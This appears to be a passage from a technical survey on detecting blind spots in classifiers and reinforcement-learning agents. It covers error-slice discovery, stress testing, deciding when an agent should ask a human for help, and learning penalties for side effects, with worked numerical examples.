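A bandit that finds a group of inputs with many errors keeps returning to it, so the tester may end up with 50 pictures of the same kind of white dog. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) object that the bandit gets as much reward for a second, nearly identical error as for a new kind of error. The reward also does not depend on whether an error lies among many similar inputs or very few.

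Their alternative rewards a set of discovered errors, S, for how well it represents the rest of the data:

U(S) = Σₓ c(x) · max over s in S of sim(x, s).

The sum runs over all confident predictions x, c(x) is the classifier's confidence, and sim is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. For each input, only the similarity to the nearest discovered error counts, so finding a near-duplicate of a known error adds almost nothing.

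Suppose a classifier has labeled 100 white dogs and 40 brown dogs as cats, each with a confidence of 1. Suppose also that the similarity between two dogs is 0.9 if they are the same color and 0.1 if they are not. Finding one white dog is worth about 100 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.1 = 94. A second white dog then adds almost nothing, while a brown dog adds 40 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 32.

The tester doesn't know in advance which images are errors, so the method multiplies the possible gain by the estimated probability of an error. If that probability is 0.9 for another white dog and 0.3 for a brown one, the expected gains are roughly 0 and 9.6. The method therefore queries the brown dog, whereas a search that only counts errors would choose the white one. After each query, the method updates the probability for the whole group by combining the starting estimate with the share of errors found in that group.

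Bansal and Weld rebuilt the four datasets, this time leaving black cats out of the image training data. They compared their method with the bandit and with an idealized search that knows where all the errors are:

| Dataset | Gain over the bandit | Share of the idealized search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Subjective or objective | 24% | 63% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
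| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

On this measure, the bandit did worse even than querying the least confident predictions, reversing the earlier ranking. The researchers expected this because the bandit was not designed to maximize coverage. A team that wants to know how many kinds of failure its classifier has should reward coverage. Near-duplicates are less of a drawback for a team that already knows the kinds and needs many examples of each for retraining.

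### Sorting the errors of image models

A developer with a large set of correctly labeled images can find errors without an oracle by comparing the model's predictions with the labels. The remaining problem is to sort thousands of errors into groups that a person can understand, which researchers call error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a coherent set of inputs on which the model's average loss exceeds its overall average by a chosen margin.

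Most of the methods turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for clusters with many errors. Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, a separate model trained on images with captions. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which uses the tested model's own embeddings. PlaneSpot compresses them to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence, and ranks the clusters by their error rate times their number of errors.

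These methods are hard to test because nobody has a complete list of a real model's failures. Plumb and colleagues therefore planted failures in their models by mislabeling some of the training images. For example, a model trained on synthetic pictures of simple shapes might fail whenever a square and a circle appear together. They also planted failures in models trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The table gives the average share of planted failures that each method found.

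| Method | Synthetic pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The best method missed about half of the planted failures in photographs, even though the researchers had relaxed the standard for finding one. For synthetic pictures, a group counted toward a planted failure only if at least 80 percent of its images belonged to that failure, and such groups together had to cover at least 80 percent of the failure. For photographs, both thresholds were 50 percent. All the methods did worse when a model had several failures, often because they merged the failures into one group. Most also had more trouble with narrowly defined failures, such as elephants with people, than with broad ones such as zebras.

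Plumb and colleagues point out that planted failures may differ from natural ones. Mislabeled training images teach a model to give the wrong answer, whereas a natural blind spot can arise because the training data contain no relevant images.

### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A group of errors is useful only if someone can describe it correctly. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of zebras standing near people. If a method groups the 10 percent it misses, a developer who sees only those errors may wrongly conclude that the model always fails on images of zebras with people.

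Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often this kind of mistake happens. They gave 15 computer science students groups of images from *Domino*, *PlaneSpot* or a random selection of errors, and asked them to describe where the model did badly. The researchers then collected new images that fitted each description. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

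Descriptions based on *Domino* were correct 73 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for *PlaneSpot* and 35 percent for random errors. Only the difference between *Domino* and random errors was statistically significant. How well a description fitted the group barely predicted whether it was correct. Even when at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, only 60 percent of descriptions were correct, about the same as the overall rate for the two methods. Three people saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

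Coherent groups can therefore be misleading, even though many earlier evaluations used them as a sign of success. A developer should test a description on fresh images before paying for new training data.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a test of this kind into the search. A language model generates some descriptions of possible failures, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and others come from captions of the actual images. A second model, which takes both images and text, scores how well each object fits a description. The method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves. Because it looks for the steepest rise in any part of the data, a few descriptions could pass by chance.

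Zhang and colleagues also created a benchmark for object detection from about 12,000 images. Experts defined 42 kinds of failure, half for detection and half for image segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. In the detection test, *GH-ESD* reached a precision of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. Precision here is the share of a discovered group's ten most typical members that belong to the matching expert-defined group. The benchmark replaces all errors outside the expert-defined groups with correct answers, so it is tidier than a real detector's output.

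*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) also tries to identify the cause of each failure. It works with models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then base their answer on those concepts. The method finds the concepts that most influenced the wrong answers and groups the errors by their predicted concepts. On four datasets with known error groups, it reached a precision between 0.78 and 1.0. It beat *Domino* and the other methods in all but one comparison, where it roughly tied with one of them.

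In one test, a model had to add two handwritten digits. In some errors, the model got a concept wrong by reading a 3 as a 2. In others, it read two 1s correctly but gave the wrong sum. Most pairs of 1s in training were red. Better recognition of 3s would fix the first problem, and training on more pairs of 1s in other colors would fix the second. The method needs a complete set of labeled concepts, so it can't identify a cause that is missing from that set.

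### From single inputs to whole runs

A classifier's inputs are usually largely unrelated, but the states and labels an agent collects on a drive come in clusters. If each encounter with an ambulance lasts 40 steps, a bandit that counts every state as a separate query makes its exploration bonus for that group more than six times too small, and may stop sampling the group after a few similar encounters. It should group encounters rather than individual states, and count each encounter once. A tester who trains an error predictor also has to put all the states from one encounter in either the training data or the test data.

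Agents also require a different kind of query. A tester can ask for the label of any image in a pool, but can judge what an agent does in a state only after the agent gets there. Each query is therefore a whole run, for which the tester chooses a starting point, a route and perhaps the surrounding traffic. If 2 percent of runs with a given setup reach the situation of interest, each useful label takes 50 runs on average, so the bandit should compare setups by errors found per hour of driving. A coverage-based search also needs a measure of similarity between runs, so that it doesn't count five nearly identical overtaking maneuvers as five discoveries.

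Recorded drives partly avoid this problem. A program can feed the recorded observations to the policy, note which action it would have taken, and ask a person about selected moments. The results depend heavily on the features used to group these moments. If the program uses the car's own features, ambulances fall into the group of large white vehicles. If they make up 0.5 percent of that group, the bandit will find almost no errors there and turn to other groups. The original video shows lights and markings, so grouping by what it shows could put ambulances in a separate group, where nearly every query would reveal an error. The search can therefore find a feature missing from the agent's representation if the recording contains it.

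### What counts as a confident error for an agent

An image has a correct label, but in many states several actions are acceptable. A search that rewarded every action mismatch would soon concentrate on states where people have different habits. The oracle should judge how much value the agent's action loses, so that a slow lane change counts for less than a collision.

Confidence also means something different for a policy than for a classifier. A policy that could pass an obstacle equally well on either side may give each action a probability of 50 percent without any uncertainty about whether both are safe. A search limited to states where one action has a probability above 65 percent would skip this state, even if both actions are in fact dangerous. The agent's estimate of future reward is a better guide, because the closest equivalent to an unknown unknown is a state where that estimate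 is high but the agent's action leads to a very low return. In the ambulance example, the car's estimated reward for driving on is 1, but it receives −100.

### Searching without causing harm

When a classifier mislabels a test image, nothing happens to the dog. Letting a car drive on in front of a real ambulance to see what happens is another matter, and adding the harm to the bandit's reward doesn't solve the problem. If a share p of queries in a group reveal an error, each error is worth 1 to the tester, and each causes harm h, the average reward is

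p·(1 − h).

When h is 100, the average reward is −49.5 for a group where half the queries reveal an error and 0 for a group with no errors, so the bandit learns to avoid the situations it was supposed to find.

The tester has to separate finding an error from letting the agent carry it out. In shadow mode, a person drives while the system only logs the policy's proposed actions. This is safe, but the log covers only states that a careful driver reaches, so it has the same gap as demonstration data. A closed track with a dummy ambulance lets the agent make the mistake itself, but only if the tester has thought to include an ambulance. Putting the agent back in a simulator is the cheapest way to let it fail freely.

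### Errors that lead to other errors

A classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect which image comes next, whereas an agent's mistake can lead to more mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs of 50 steps, and in ten of them it takes a wrong turn at step 20 and acts unacceptably from then on. The log contains 310 bad steps, about 6 percent of the total, but only ten of them are original mistakes. Sorting all 310 into groups would mostly show how the agent behaves after a wrong turn.

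The search should group runs by their first unacceptable action. In a simulator, the tester can check whether that action caused the later ones by returning to the step before it, substituting an acceptable action, and letting the agent continue. If the run still fails, something else caused the failure.

Repairing an agent also makes the old results out of date, since an agent that no longer takes the wrong turn will visit new places. The tester therefore needs to search again after every repair. Even for classifiers, Plumb and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can worsen others.

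### Stress testing in a simulator

Random testing is slow even in a simulator. If an agent fails in one run out of 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Stress testing shortens the search by steering the simulation towards failures.

One version, adaptive stress testing, treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem of its own. A second program controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of pedestrians, and earns a reward when the tested agent fails. Because a sufficiently bizarre sequence of events would defeat any driver, the program also pays a penalty for unlikely disturbances. Among all the sequences x₁, x₂, … that make the agent fail, it looks for the one that maximizes

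log P(x₁) + log P(x₂) + …

Suppose a collision can follow either one extreme sensor error, which has probability 0.001, or three mild errors in a row, which have probability 0.2 each. The extreme error scores −6.9, the natural log of its probability. The three mild errors have a combined probability of 0.008 and score −4.8, so the search reports them as the more likely route to a collision.

Another approach changes how often each starting condition comes up, then corrects for the change. Suppose 1 percent of runs start on ice, the agent fails in 1 percent of those, and it never fails elsewhere. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 ordinary runs would probably show no failure. If the tester instead starts half of the 1,000 runs on ice, about five fail. Ice is 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, so each failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure:

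estimated failure rate = 5 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 1/10,000.

The tester has to guess which conditions are dangerous. A model can learn to predict them from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often and so provide more examples. The estimated failure rate remains correct on average as long as every condition that can cause a failure still has some chance of being tested. But if the finished agent fails under conditions where earlier versions didn't, the model will direct tests away from those conditions.

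Stress testing can expose undertraining and find features that the simulator contains but the agent rarely encountered. If the simulator includes ice, the search will probably find it. Like domain randomization, however, stress testing can't produce an ambulance if the simulator has none. The simulator's reward also defines what counts as a failure, so without a penalty for blocking an ambulance, continuing to drive always counts as a success. A million runs without a failure would not change the probability that the car makes this mistake on a real road.

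The classifier methods don't have this limitation, because their inputs come from outside the training data. Lakkaraju and colleagues' test set contained white dogs, and the workers in *Beat the Machine* could choose any page on the web. An agent's testers can also look outside the simulator, by using recordings of real roads or asking ambulance crews and driving instructors which situations they expect a car to get wrong. Once those situations are in the simulator, testers can use stress testing to find when the agent fails in them.

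## Using the predictions: asking for help, handing over control and avoiding risky states

A blind-spot model predicts when the simulator policy's action may be unacceptable, but it doesn't supply a better one. The agent has to get an action from someone else, choose a cautious one, or avoid the situation.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues have the agent turn to the oracle, in a procedure they call oracle-in-the-loop execution. At each step:

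1. The blind-spot model scores the current observation.
2. If the score is below the threshold, the agent follows the simulator policy.
3. If the score is above it, the agent asks the oracle for the best action and takes it.

The oracle supplies one action at a time. If the next observation is also above the threshold, the agent asks again.

### Results in the two games

In Flappy Bird, the bird should fly low at copper pipes but can't tell copper from steel. The table shows the reward in the changed game and the share of steps in which the agent asked for help.

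| Agent | Strict oracle: reward | Steps with a question | Lenient oracle: reward | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Model from corrections | −147.2 | 21% | −125.4 | 14% |
| Model from demonstrations, compared by action | −197.8 | 20% | −186.5 | 23% |
| Model from demonstrations, reviewed | −151.2 | 25% | −373.5 | 5% |
| Never asks | −318.8 | 0% | −316.2 | 0% |

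With corrections from a lenient oracle, the agent closed 58 percent of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking at only 14 percent of steps. It presumably still flew high at copper pipes fairly often, since that loses 100 points and a crash loses only 10.

The agent did worse with reviewed demonstrations from a lenient oracle than when it never asked for help. As in Catcher, the lenient oracle labels the early mismatches "acceptable" when it reviews them. Here, those are the states where the demonstrator flew low and the agent would have climbed. In the game, the agent therefore climbs without asking and reaches heights that no demonstration covered, where its model has no data for predicting danger.

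This explains the low reward, but not why the agent did worse than one that never asked. Occasional help may have kept the bird in the game longer, so it met more copper pipes at the wrong height. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since the published table gives no margins of error.

In Catcher, the timing of a question can matter more than the accuracy of the map. With a lenient oracle, the map from unreviewed demonstrations had an F1 score of about 0.2, yet the agent earned a good reward. It asked for help while the bad fruit was still some distance to the side, and the oracle moved the paddle further away, so the agent rarely got into danger. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2020 that with corrections, the agent asked fewer questions but earned a lower reward. When a game began with the paddle already close to a bad fruit, the agent had no labels for that situation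 and didn't know to move away.

These experiments compare the blind-spot model only with never asking and always asking. Asking at random steps would also give some benefit, but nobody measured how much. Indirect evidence suggests that the choice of steps matters. With a strict oracle, two Flappy Bird agents asked at 20 and 21 percent of steps, but their rewards differed by about 50 points.

### When a question is worth its cost

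Ramakrishnan and colleagues set the threshold so that the model flags the estimated share of blind spots, which goes wrong if that estimate is too low. They suggest weighing the cost of a mistake against the cost of a question but leave this to future work. The basic rule is simple. Let q be the chance that the policy's next action is an error, H the cost of an error, and c the cost of asking. If the oracle always gives an acceptable action, the agent should ask when

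q·H > c, or equivalently q > c/H.

If an error costs 100 and a question costs 1, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 1 percent.

A blind-spot model doesn't estimate q, however, only the probability that an observation is a blind spot. To get the chance of an error, the agent must multiply this probability by the share of encounters that are dangerous if the observation is a blind spot:

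q = P(blind spot) × share of dangerous encounters.

The difference can reverse the decision:

| Observation | Probability of a blind spot | Dangerous encounters, if a blind spot | Chance of error | Expected cost of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2 | Ask |
| B | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5 | Act |
| C | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10 | Ask |

The agent should ask for help at A and C but not at B. A and B are both certain to be blind spots and C is probably safe, yet asking is most valuable at C. No single threshold on the blind-spot probability gets all three decisions right, because any threshold low enough to flag C also flags B.

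An agent could estimate q directly from the share of error labels, provided that each label is reliable and real states appear in their natural proportions. To be 95 percent confident that q is below c/H, it needs about 3H/c labels, none of which marks an error. That is 300 labels if an error is 100 times as bad as asking a question, and 30,000 if it is 10,000 times as bad. The agent therefore needs the most evidence in situations where errors are most serious, but a careful demonstrator provides the least evidence there.

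The rule changes if the oracle also makes mistakes. If its answer is wrong with probability r, asking reduces the expected loss from errors by only (q − r)·H. With q at 2 percent and r at 1.5 percent, the reduction is 0.5, so asking is no longer worthwhile if each question carries a penalty of 1.

The agent may also need fewer questions if it asks about the missing feature rather than which action to take. Suppose a large white vehicle follows the car for 20 seconds and has a 2 percent chance of being an ambulance, and each question carries a penalty of 1. If the car asks every second what to do, it incurs a total penalty of 20 to avoid an expected loss of 2. If it asks once whether the vehicle is an ambulance and remembers the answer, the penalty is 1. The oracle in these experiments supplies only actions and doesn't explicitly identify the missing feature, so the agent has to keep asking.

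### Classifiers that abstain or defer

Classifiers with a reject option follow the same rule. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.1 for leaving the input to a person, the classifier should abstain whenever its confidence is below 90 percent. This works as long as its confidence is accurate. A classifier that labels a white dog as a cat with 95 percent confidence would not abstain, and a simulator-trained car that has high confidence about the ambulance would keep control. The estimated chance of error therefore has to come from a source other than the model's own confidence, such as labels from an oracle.

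Deferral also accounts for the person's errors. The system passes an input to the person if its own expected loss is higher than the person's expected loss plus the cost of the person's time. Without that cost, the rule is the same as the hand-over rule for an agent and a human who both have blind spots. To learn which inputs the person handles better, the system needs examples that include both the correct answer and the person's answer.

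Deciding when to ask is also difficult because each answer changes which situations the agent meets next. If each question carries a penalty of 1, an early question that keeps the car out of a narrow street may prevent the need for ten later ones. Comparing penalties at each step separately would miss this benefit.

### Asking when a mistake can be final

Most learning theory tolerates mistakes as long as they become rare. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study agents for which a single mistake can be irreparable. At each step the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who then shows what they would do. The payoff, μ, is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The probability of surviving the whole run is therefore the product of all the payoffs:

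μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

An agent that is 99.9 percent safe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues measure regret, the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's. They want regret to approach zero as the run gets longer, while the agent asks for help at a shrinking share of steps. The agent never observes the payoff at each step, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened.

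The agent can learn from the mentor only if answers carry over to similar inputs. The paper calls this assumption local generalization. If x and x′ are two inputs, using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between them:

|μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help at a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

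The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, for example, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is roughly 1 in 77,000.

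The result changes if the mentor follows a simpler pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the standard setting, where no mistake is fatal. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent gives a weight to each candidate for the mentor's policy.
2. At randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the candidates that would have acted differently.
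3. At other steps, it draws a candidate according to the weights and considers the action that candidate proposes.
4. It takes this action only if the mentor has chosen the same one for a similar input. Otherwise it asks.

Learning the weights keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be. Together they make regret and the rate of questions approach zero. With two actions and n numbers per input, the rate of questions falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)) and the regret as T^(−1/(2n+1)).

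These bounds shrink slowly when the input has several dimensions. Without constants and logarithms, the bound after a million steps is 10 percent for one dimension, 37 percent for three, as in Catcher, and 53 percent for five, as in Flappy Bird. These figures show how the bounds scale and don't predict how often an actual agent would ask for help.

The guarantee fails when a feature is missing, because the theory treats the mentor's action as a function of the agent's input. A driver who can tell an ambulance from a van acts differently in two situations that give the car the same input. Suppose the car asks about a large white van and the driver shows it that driving on is fine. If the next large white vehicle is an ambulance, it is still at distance zero from that example, so the similarity check approves driving on. Random questions would reveal some conflicting answers, but if most of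 the vehicles are vans, the candidates that drive on keep the highest weights.

The theory fits better when the input includes a feature that the agent ignores. If the car's input includes flashing lights and the distance measure depends on them, the ambulance counts as far from every van the car has asked about, so the car asks for help again. The algorithm doesn't require the relevant features to be specified in advance.

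The 2024 model leaves out one important aspect of acting over time: the agent is judged against what the mentor would have done with the same inputs. <br>

In a real task, the agent's own earlier actions also determine which situations it meets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which some actions have permanent effects. It proves that, without resets, an agent can earn nearly as much reward per step as its benchmark while asking for help less and less often. This addresses cases like the two doors that lock behind the agent.

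### How well agents decide when to ask

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help. The agent can hand control to an expert for several steps and decides when to take it back. It has mastered its training tasks, but it has to learn when to hand over control without having encountered the expert or the unfamiliar tasks used in the test.

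Each step under the expert's control has a price. With R as the reward for the step, the agent's score is

R − k·(expert's average reward per step),

where k is a setting between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points over 50 steps, its average is 0.2. At k = 0.5, leaving the whole task to the expert earns 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5. At k = 1, it earns nothing. Danesh and colleagues combine the results across several values of k, since users differ in how much they value the expert's time.

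A method can be tuned without the expert by simulating the situation on the training tasks, with an undertrained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 test environments, which included grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm.

No method came first in more than three environments. One of the strongest asked for help at random, with a tuned probability. This may work because an agent often has several chances to get help before a mistake becomes serious. An agent that asks with a probability of 14 percent at each of ten steps before a danger has a 78 percent chance of asking at least once. The blind-spot experiments did not compare the learned map with random questions asked at the same rate. This result makes that omission more important, because a learned map should have to beat random asking.

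Danesh and colleagues also trained hand-over policies with full access to the expert and the test tasks. These did much better than the practical methods in 10 of the 19 environments, so the practical methods had a lot of room for improvement. The policies with full access usually worked better when they received the raw observations than when they received only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't develop easily usable information about its own uncertainty.

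Simple measures of confidence beat a novelty detector by a significant margin in 10 environments, but this doesn't make confidence a good guide to missing features. The agent and the expert receive the same state in the formal setup, so the agent fails because the tasks are unfamiliar, not because it lacks information the expert has. The experts are programs that respond instantly, with a fixed penalty for each request, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable rehearsal.

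### When help comes too late

The warehouse robot shows why asking for help isn't always enough. It travels at 2 meters per second and starts braking 0.4 meters from a shelf, which is too late on a wet floor. At that speed, it covers those 0.4 meters in 0.2 seconds. If a remote helper takes two seconds to answer, the robot has to ask 4 meters earlier, before it reaches the observation flagged on its map.

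It could instead slow down to 1 meter per second on the way. It would then stop within 0.26 meters even on a wet floor, so it wouldn't need to know whether the floor is wet. Covering the last 3 meters at the lower speed adds 1.5 seconds to the trip.

To choose such actions, the agent has to include risk in its plans. It can use a transition model to predict the observations along each possible route and add the expected cost of errors to the cost of the task:

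cost of a plan = cost of the task + sum of q·H over the predicted observations.

Consider a route of 30 steps that includes 10 steps with a 2 percent chance of an error each, and a safe detour of 38 steps. If each step costs 1, a question costs 1 and an error costs 100, the choices are:

| Plan | Cost of steps | Questions | Expected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, no questions | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
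| Short route, with questions | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Detour | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |

The detour has the lowest total penalty here, but if the penalty for each question were 0.5, the short route with questions would total only 35. An agent that follows the simulator policy until it sees a flag never considers the detour, because the short route was better in the simulator.

Plans of this kind depend on the transition model. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) points out that a plan can have real-world effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. The robot's model can also make a detour look safe because the model lacks the feature that makes the detour dangerous.

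Avoidance also makes errors in the map harder to correct. If the map wrongly flags a harmless corridor and the robot stays out, the robot never collects the labels that would correct the mistake. Occasional supervised visits would provide those labels.

### Learning penalties and limiting the detour

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) presents a method for including such costs in a plan. It defines negative side effects as undesirable effects of an agent's actions that the agent's model leaves out. In its example, a robot has to push a box across a room quickly. The robot's model covers everything it needs for the task but ignores what happens to a rug, so the robot pushes the box over the rug and dirties it.

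In this method, the agent collects feedback about side effects, learns to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and makes a new plan that takes the penalties into account. A person can provide the feedback by giving penalties directly, approving or rejecting actions, correcting the agent, or demonstrating the task. The agent can also collect feedback by exploring on its own.

Saisubramanian and colleagues don't add the penalty to the main reward, because the two may have different units, such as minutes and cleaning costs. They give the main task priority and let the user set a slack, δ, which is the most reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. With V(π) as the expected reward of policy π on the main task and V* as the highest possible value, the agent chooses

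the policy π with the lowest expected penalty, among those with V(π) ≥ V* − δ.

Suppose the robot has three routes, each second costs 1 point, and each rug square it crosses carries a penalty of 5:

| Route | Time | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 10 seconds | 20 |
| Across one corner | 12 seconds | 5 |
| Around the rug | 14 seconds | 0 |

With no slack, the robot goes straight across the rug. With a slack of 3 seconds, it may take up to 13 seconds, so it crosses only the corner. With a slack of 5 seconds, it goes around. If going around took 100 seconds, the robot would still cross the corner with a slack of 5 seconds, which may be what the owner wants. The slack limits the loss on the main task but not the damage to the rug.

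A planner can enforce such a limit step by step. If it discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, it can allow only actions whose Q-value on the main task is within (1 − γ)·δ of the best. The discounted losses then add up to at most δ. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 5, the allowance is 0.25 per step. But this rule can exclude good detours. It forbids a single turn that commits the robot to a route worth 4 points less, even though the total loss is below δ.

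The first tests appeared in two papers by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020). In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, the method reduced side effects in three simulated domains. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* also found that different kinds of feedback introduce different biases, which affect the side effects an agent identifies. This matches experience with blind-spot maps, where demonstrations and corrections cover different states.

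Two of the test domains, a box-pushing task and a driving task with potholes, recur in later work. In the driving task, *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) gives a penalty of 2 for driving fast through a shallow pothole, which makes the ride bumpy, and 5 for driving fast through a deep one, which may damage the car. The paper uses learning from feedback, with a budget of 500, as a comparison. If the policy learned from feedback exceeds the slack, the agent discards it and returns to its original policy, which still has the side effects.

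*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) deals with side effects that depend on a sequence of actions. Its classifier was close to 100 percent accurate with about 1,700 samples for box-pushing, and close to 99 percent with about 3,500 for driving. Agents that used it caused almost no side effects in box-pushing and few in driving. For comparison, the researchers trained a version of the earlier method, which handles only immediate side effects, with 4,000 to 7,000 samples in the driving task.

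Feedback can also be made to go further by choosing its form. <br>

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has the agent request whichever kind of feedback it expects to change its beliefs most. By the paper's measure, an answer that raises the agent's estimate of the chance that an action is harmful from 50 to 90 percent is about 25 times as informative as one that raises it to 60 percent.

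Penalty learning, like blind-spot maps, works only if the agent can observe some clue to the problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the agent's representation is rich enough to learn about the side effects. If the robot can't detect rugs and 5 percent of the squares that look alike to it have one, it learns an average penalty of 0.25 for every such square. All routes of the same length then look equally bad, so the robot has no reason to go around the rug.

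They also restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. Putting the main task first makes sense when the side effect is a dirty rug. When it is a collision, the planner should first limit the risk and then look for the fastest route within that limit.

### Changing the surroundings

A person can also change the environment so that the agent's usual behavior does less harm, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. The agent shares examples of the routes it plans to take. A designer, usually a person, estimates the side effects and changes the surroundings, for instance by moving the rug. The agent then plans again with the new map. The designer must not make changes that prevent the agent from completing its task.

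Environment shaping can work even when a feature is missing, because the agent doesn't have to recognize the side effect. In the warehouse, staff could lay non-slip mats in front of the shelves so the robot wouldn't need to distinguish wet floor from dry. Shaping can also remove side effects that no route avoids. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention that Amazon improved its warehouse robots' performance by covering skylights to reduce glare and redirecting the air conditioning.

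The method requires control over the agent's surroundings and someone who can predict what the agent will do. A warehouse owner has both, but a car company doesn't control public roads, so it can't remove ambulances from them.

### Choosing between asking, handing over, stopping and avoiding

The four responses an agent can carry out itself have different requirements:

| Response | Reachable person | Time | Safe default | Transition model |
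|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an action | Yes | Enough for an answer | Needed while waiting | No |
| Hand over control | Yes, and able to operate the machine | Enough to understand the situation and take over | Needed until the person is in control | No |
| Stop | No | Enough to stop | Yes, stopping must itself be safe | No, if the stopping distance is known |
| Avoid | No, once the agent has learned the risk | Must start before the risky state | No, but a safer route must exist | Yes |

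Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee a good result. The Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin had a person available to help, time to wait and a safe default, which was to stay stopped. It still passed the bus because the person gave it the wrong answer.

Costs decide between the responses that are available. In the ambulance example, driving on in front of an ambulance costs 100, and pulling over needlessly for a van costs 1. If a question also costs 1 and always brings the right answer, the expected costs are:

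| Share of ambulances | Drive on | Ask | Pull over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 2% | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |

At 0.5 percent, the car should drive on. At 2 percent, asking has a lower expected cost than driving on, but pulling over every time has a slightly lower expected cost than asking. If each needless stop cost 5 because it blocked traffic, pulling over would have an expected cost of 4.9 and the car should ask. The cost rule for questions therefore applies only when the agent has no safe, low-cost action it can take itself.

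## Agents that learn their own representation from images or text

The agents in the blind-spot experiments describe the world with features that a designer chose: three numbers in Catcher, five in Flappy Bird and 106 in the highway game. Many robots now start from camera images, and a neural network learns during training what to extract from them. As Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, nobody can specify such a representation in advance. Blind spots still arise when two situations look alike to the agent, but the methods for finding them rely on a short list of features and on observations that recur, and camera images provide neither.

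### What a learned representation takes away

An encoder is the part of the network that turns an observation into an internal description, called the latent. The latent is often a list of a few hundred numbers, and the rest of the network uses it to choose actions.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues found ignored features by removing hand-chosen features one at a time, but removing one number from a latent doesn't test any particular feature. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) explains that a robot policy represents far more quantities than a layer of its network has numbers. Each number therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as the gripper's movement, is spread over several numbers.

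Observations also stop repeating when they are images, because even a small 64 by 64 pixel color image contains 12,288 numbers, and a slight change in the light alters many of them. The Dawid-Skene algorithm then has no multiple labels for the same observation to combine.

The training task determines which distinctions the latent keeps. If a simulator contains no ambulances, flashing lights never help the network predict anything or choose an action. The encoder may then give an ambulance and a van nearly the same latent, even though the camera recorded the lights.

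### Did the sensor or the encoder lose the distinction?

A distinction can disappear at either of two steps:

real state x → observation y = g(x) → latent z = E(y).

Sensor loss occurs when two real states produce the same observation, and it corresponds to a missing feature. Encoder loss occurs when the encoder maps two different observations to the same latent. This is the learned counterpart of an ignored feature, since the information is still in the sensor data.

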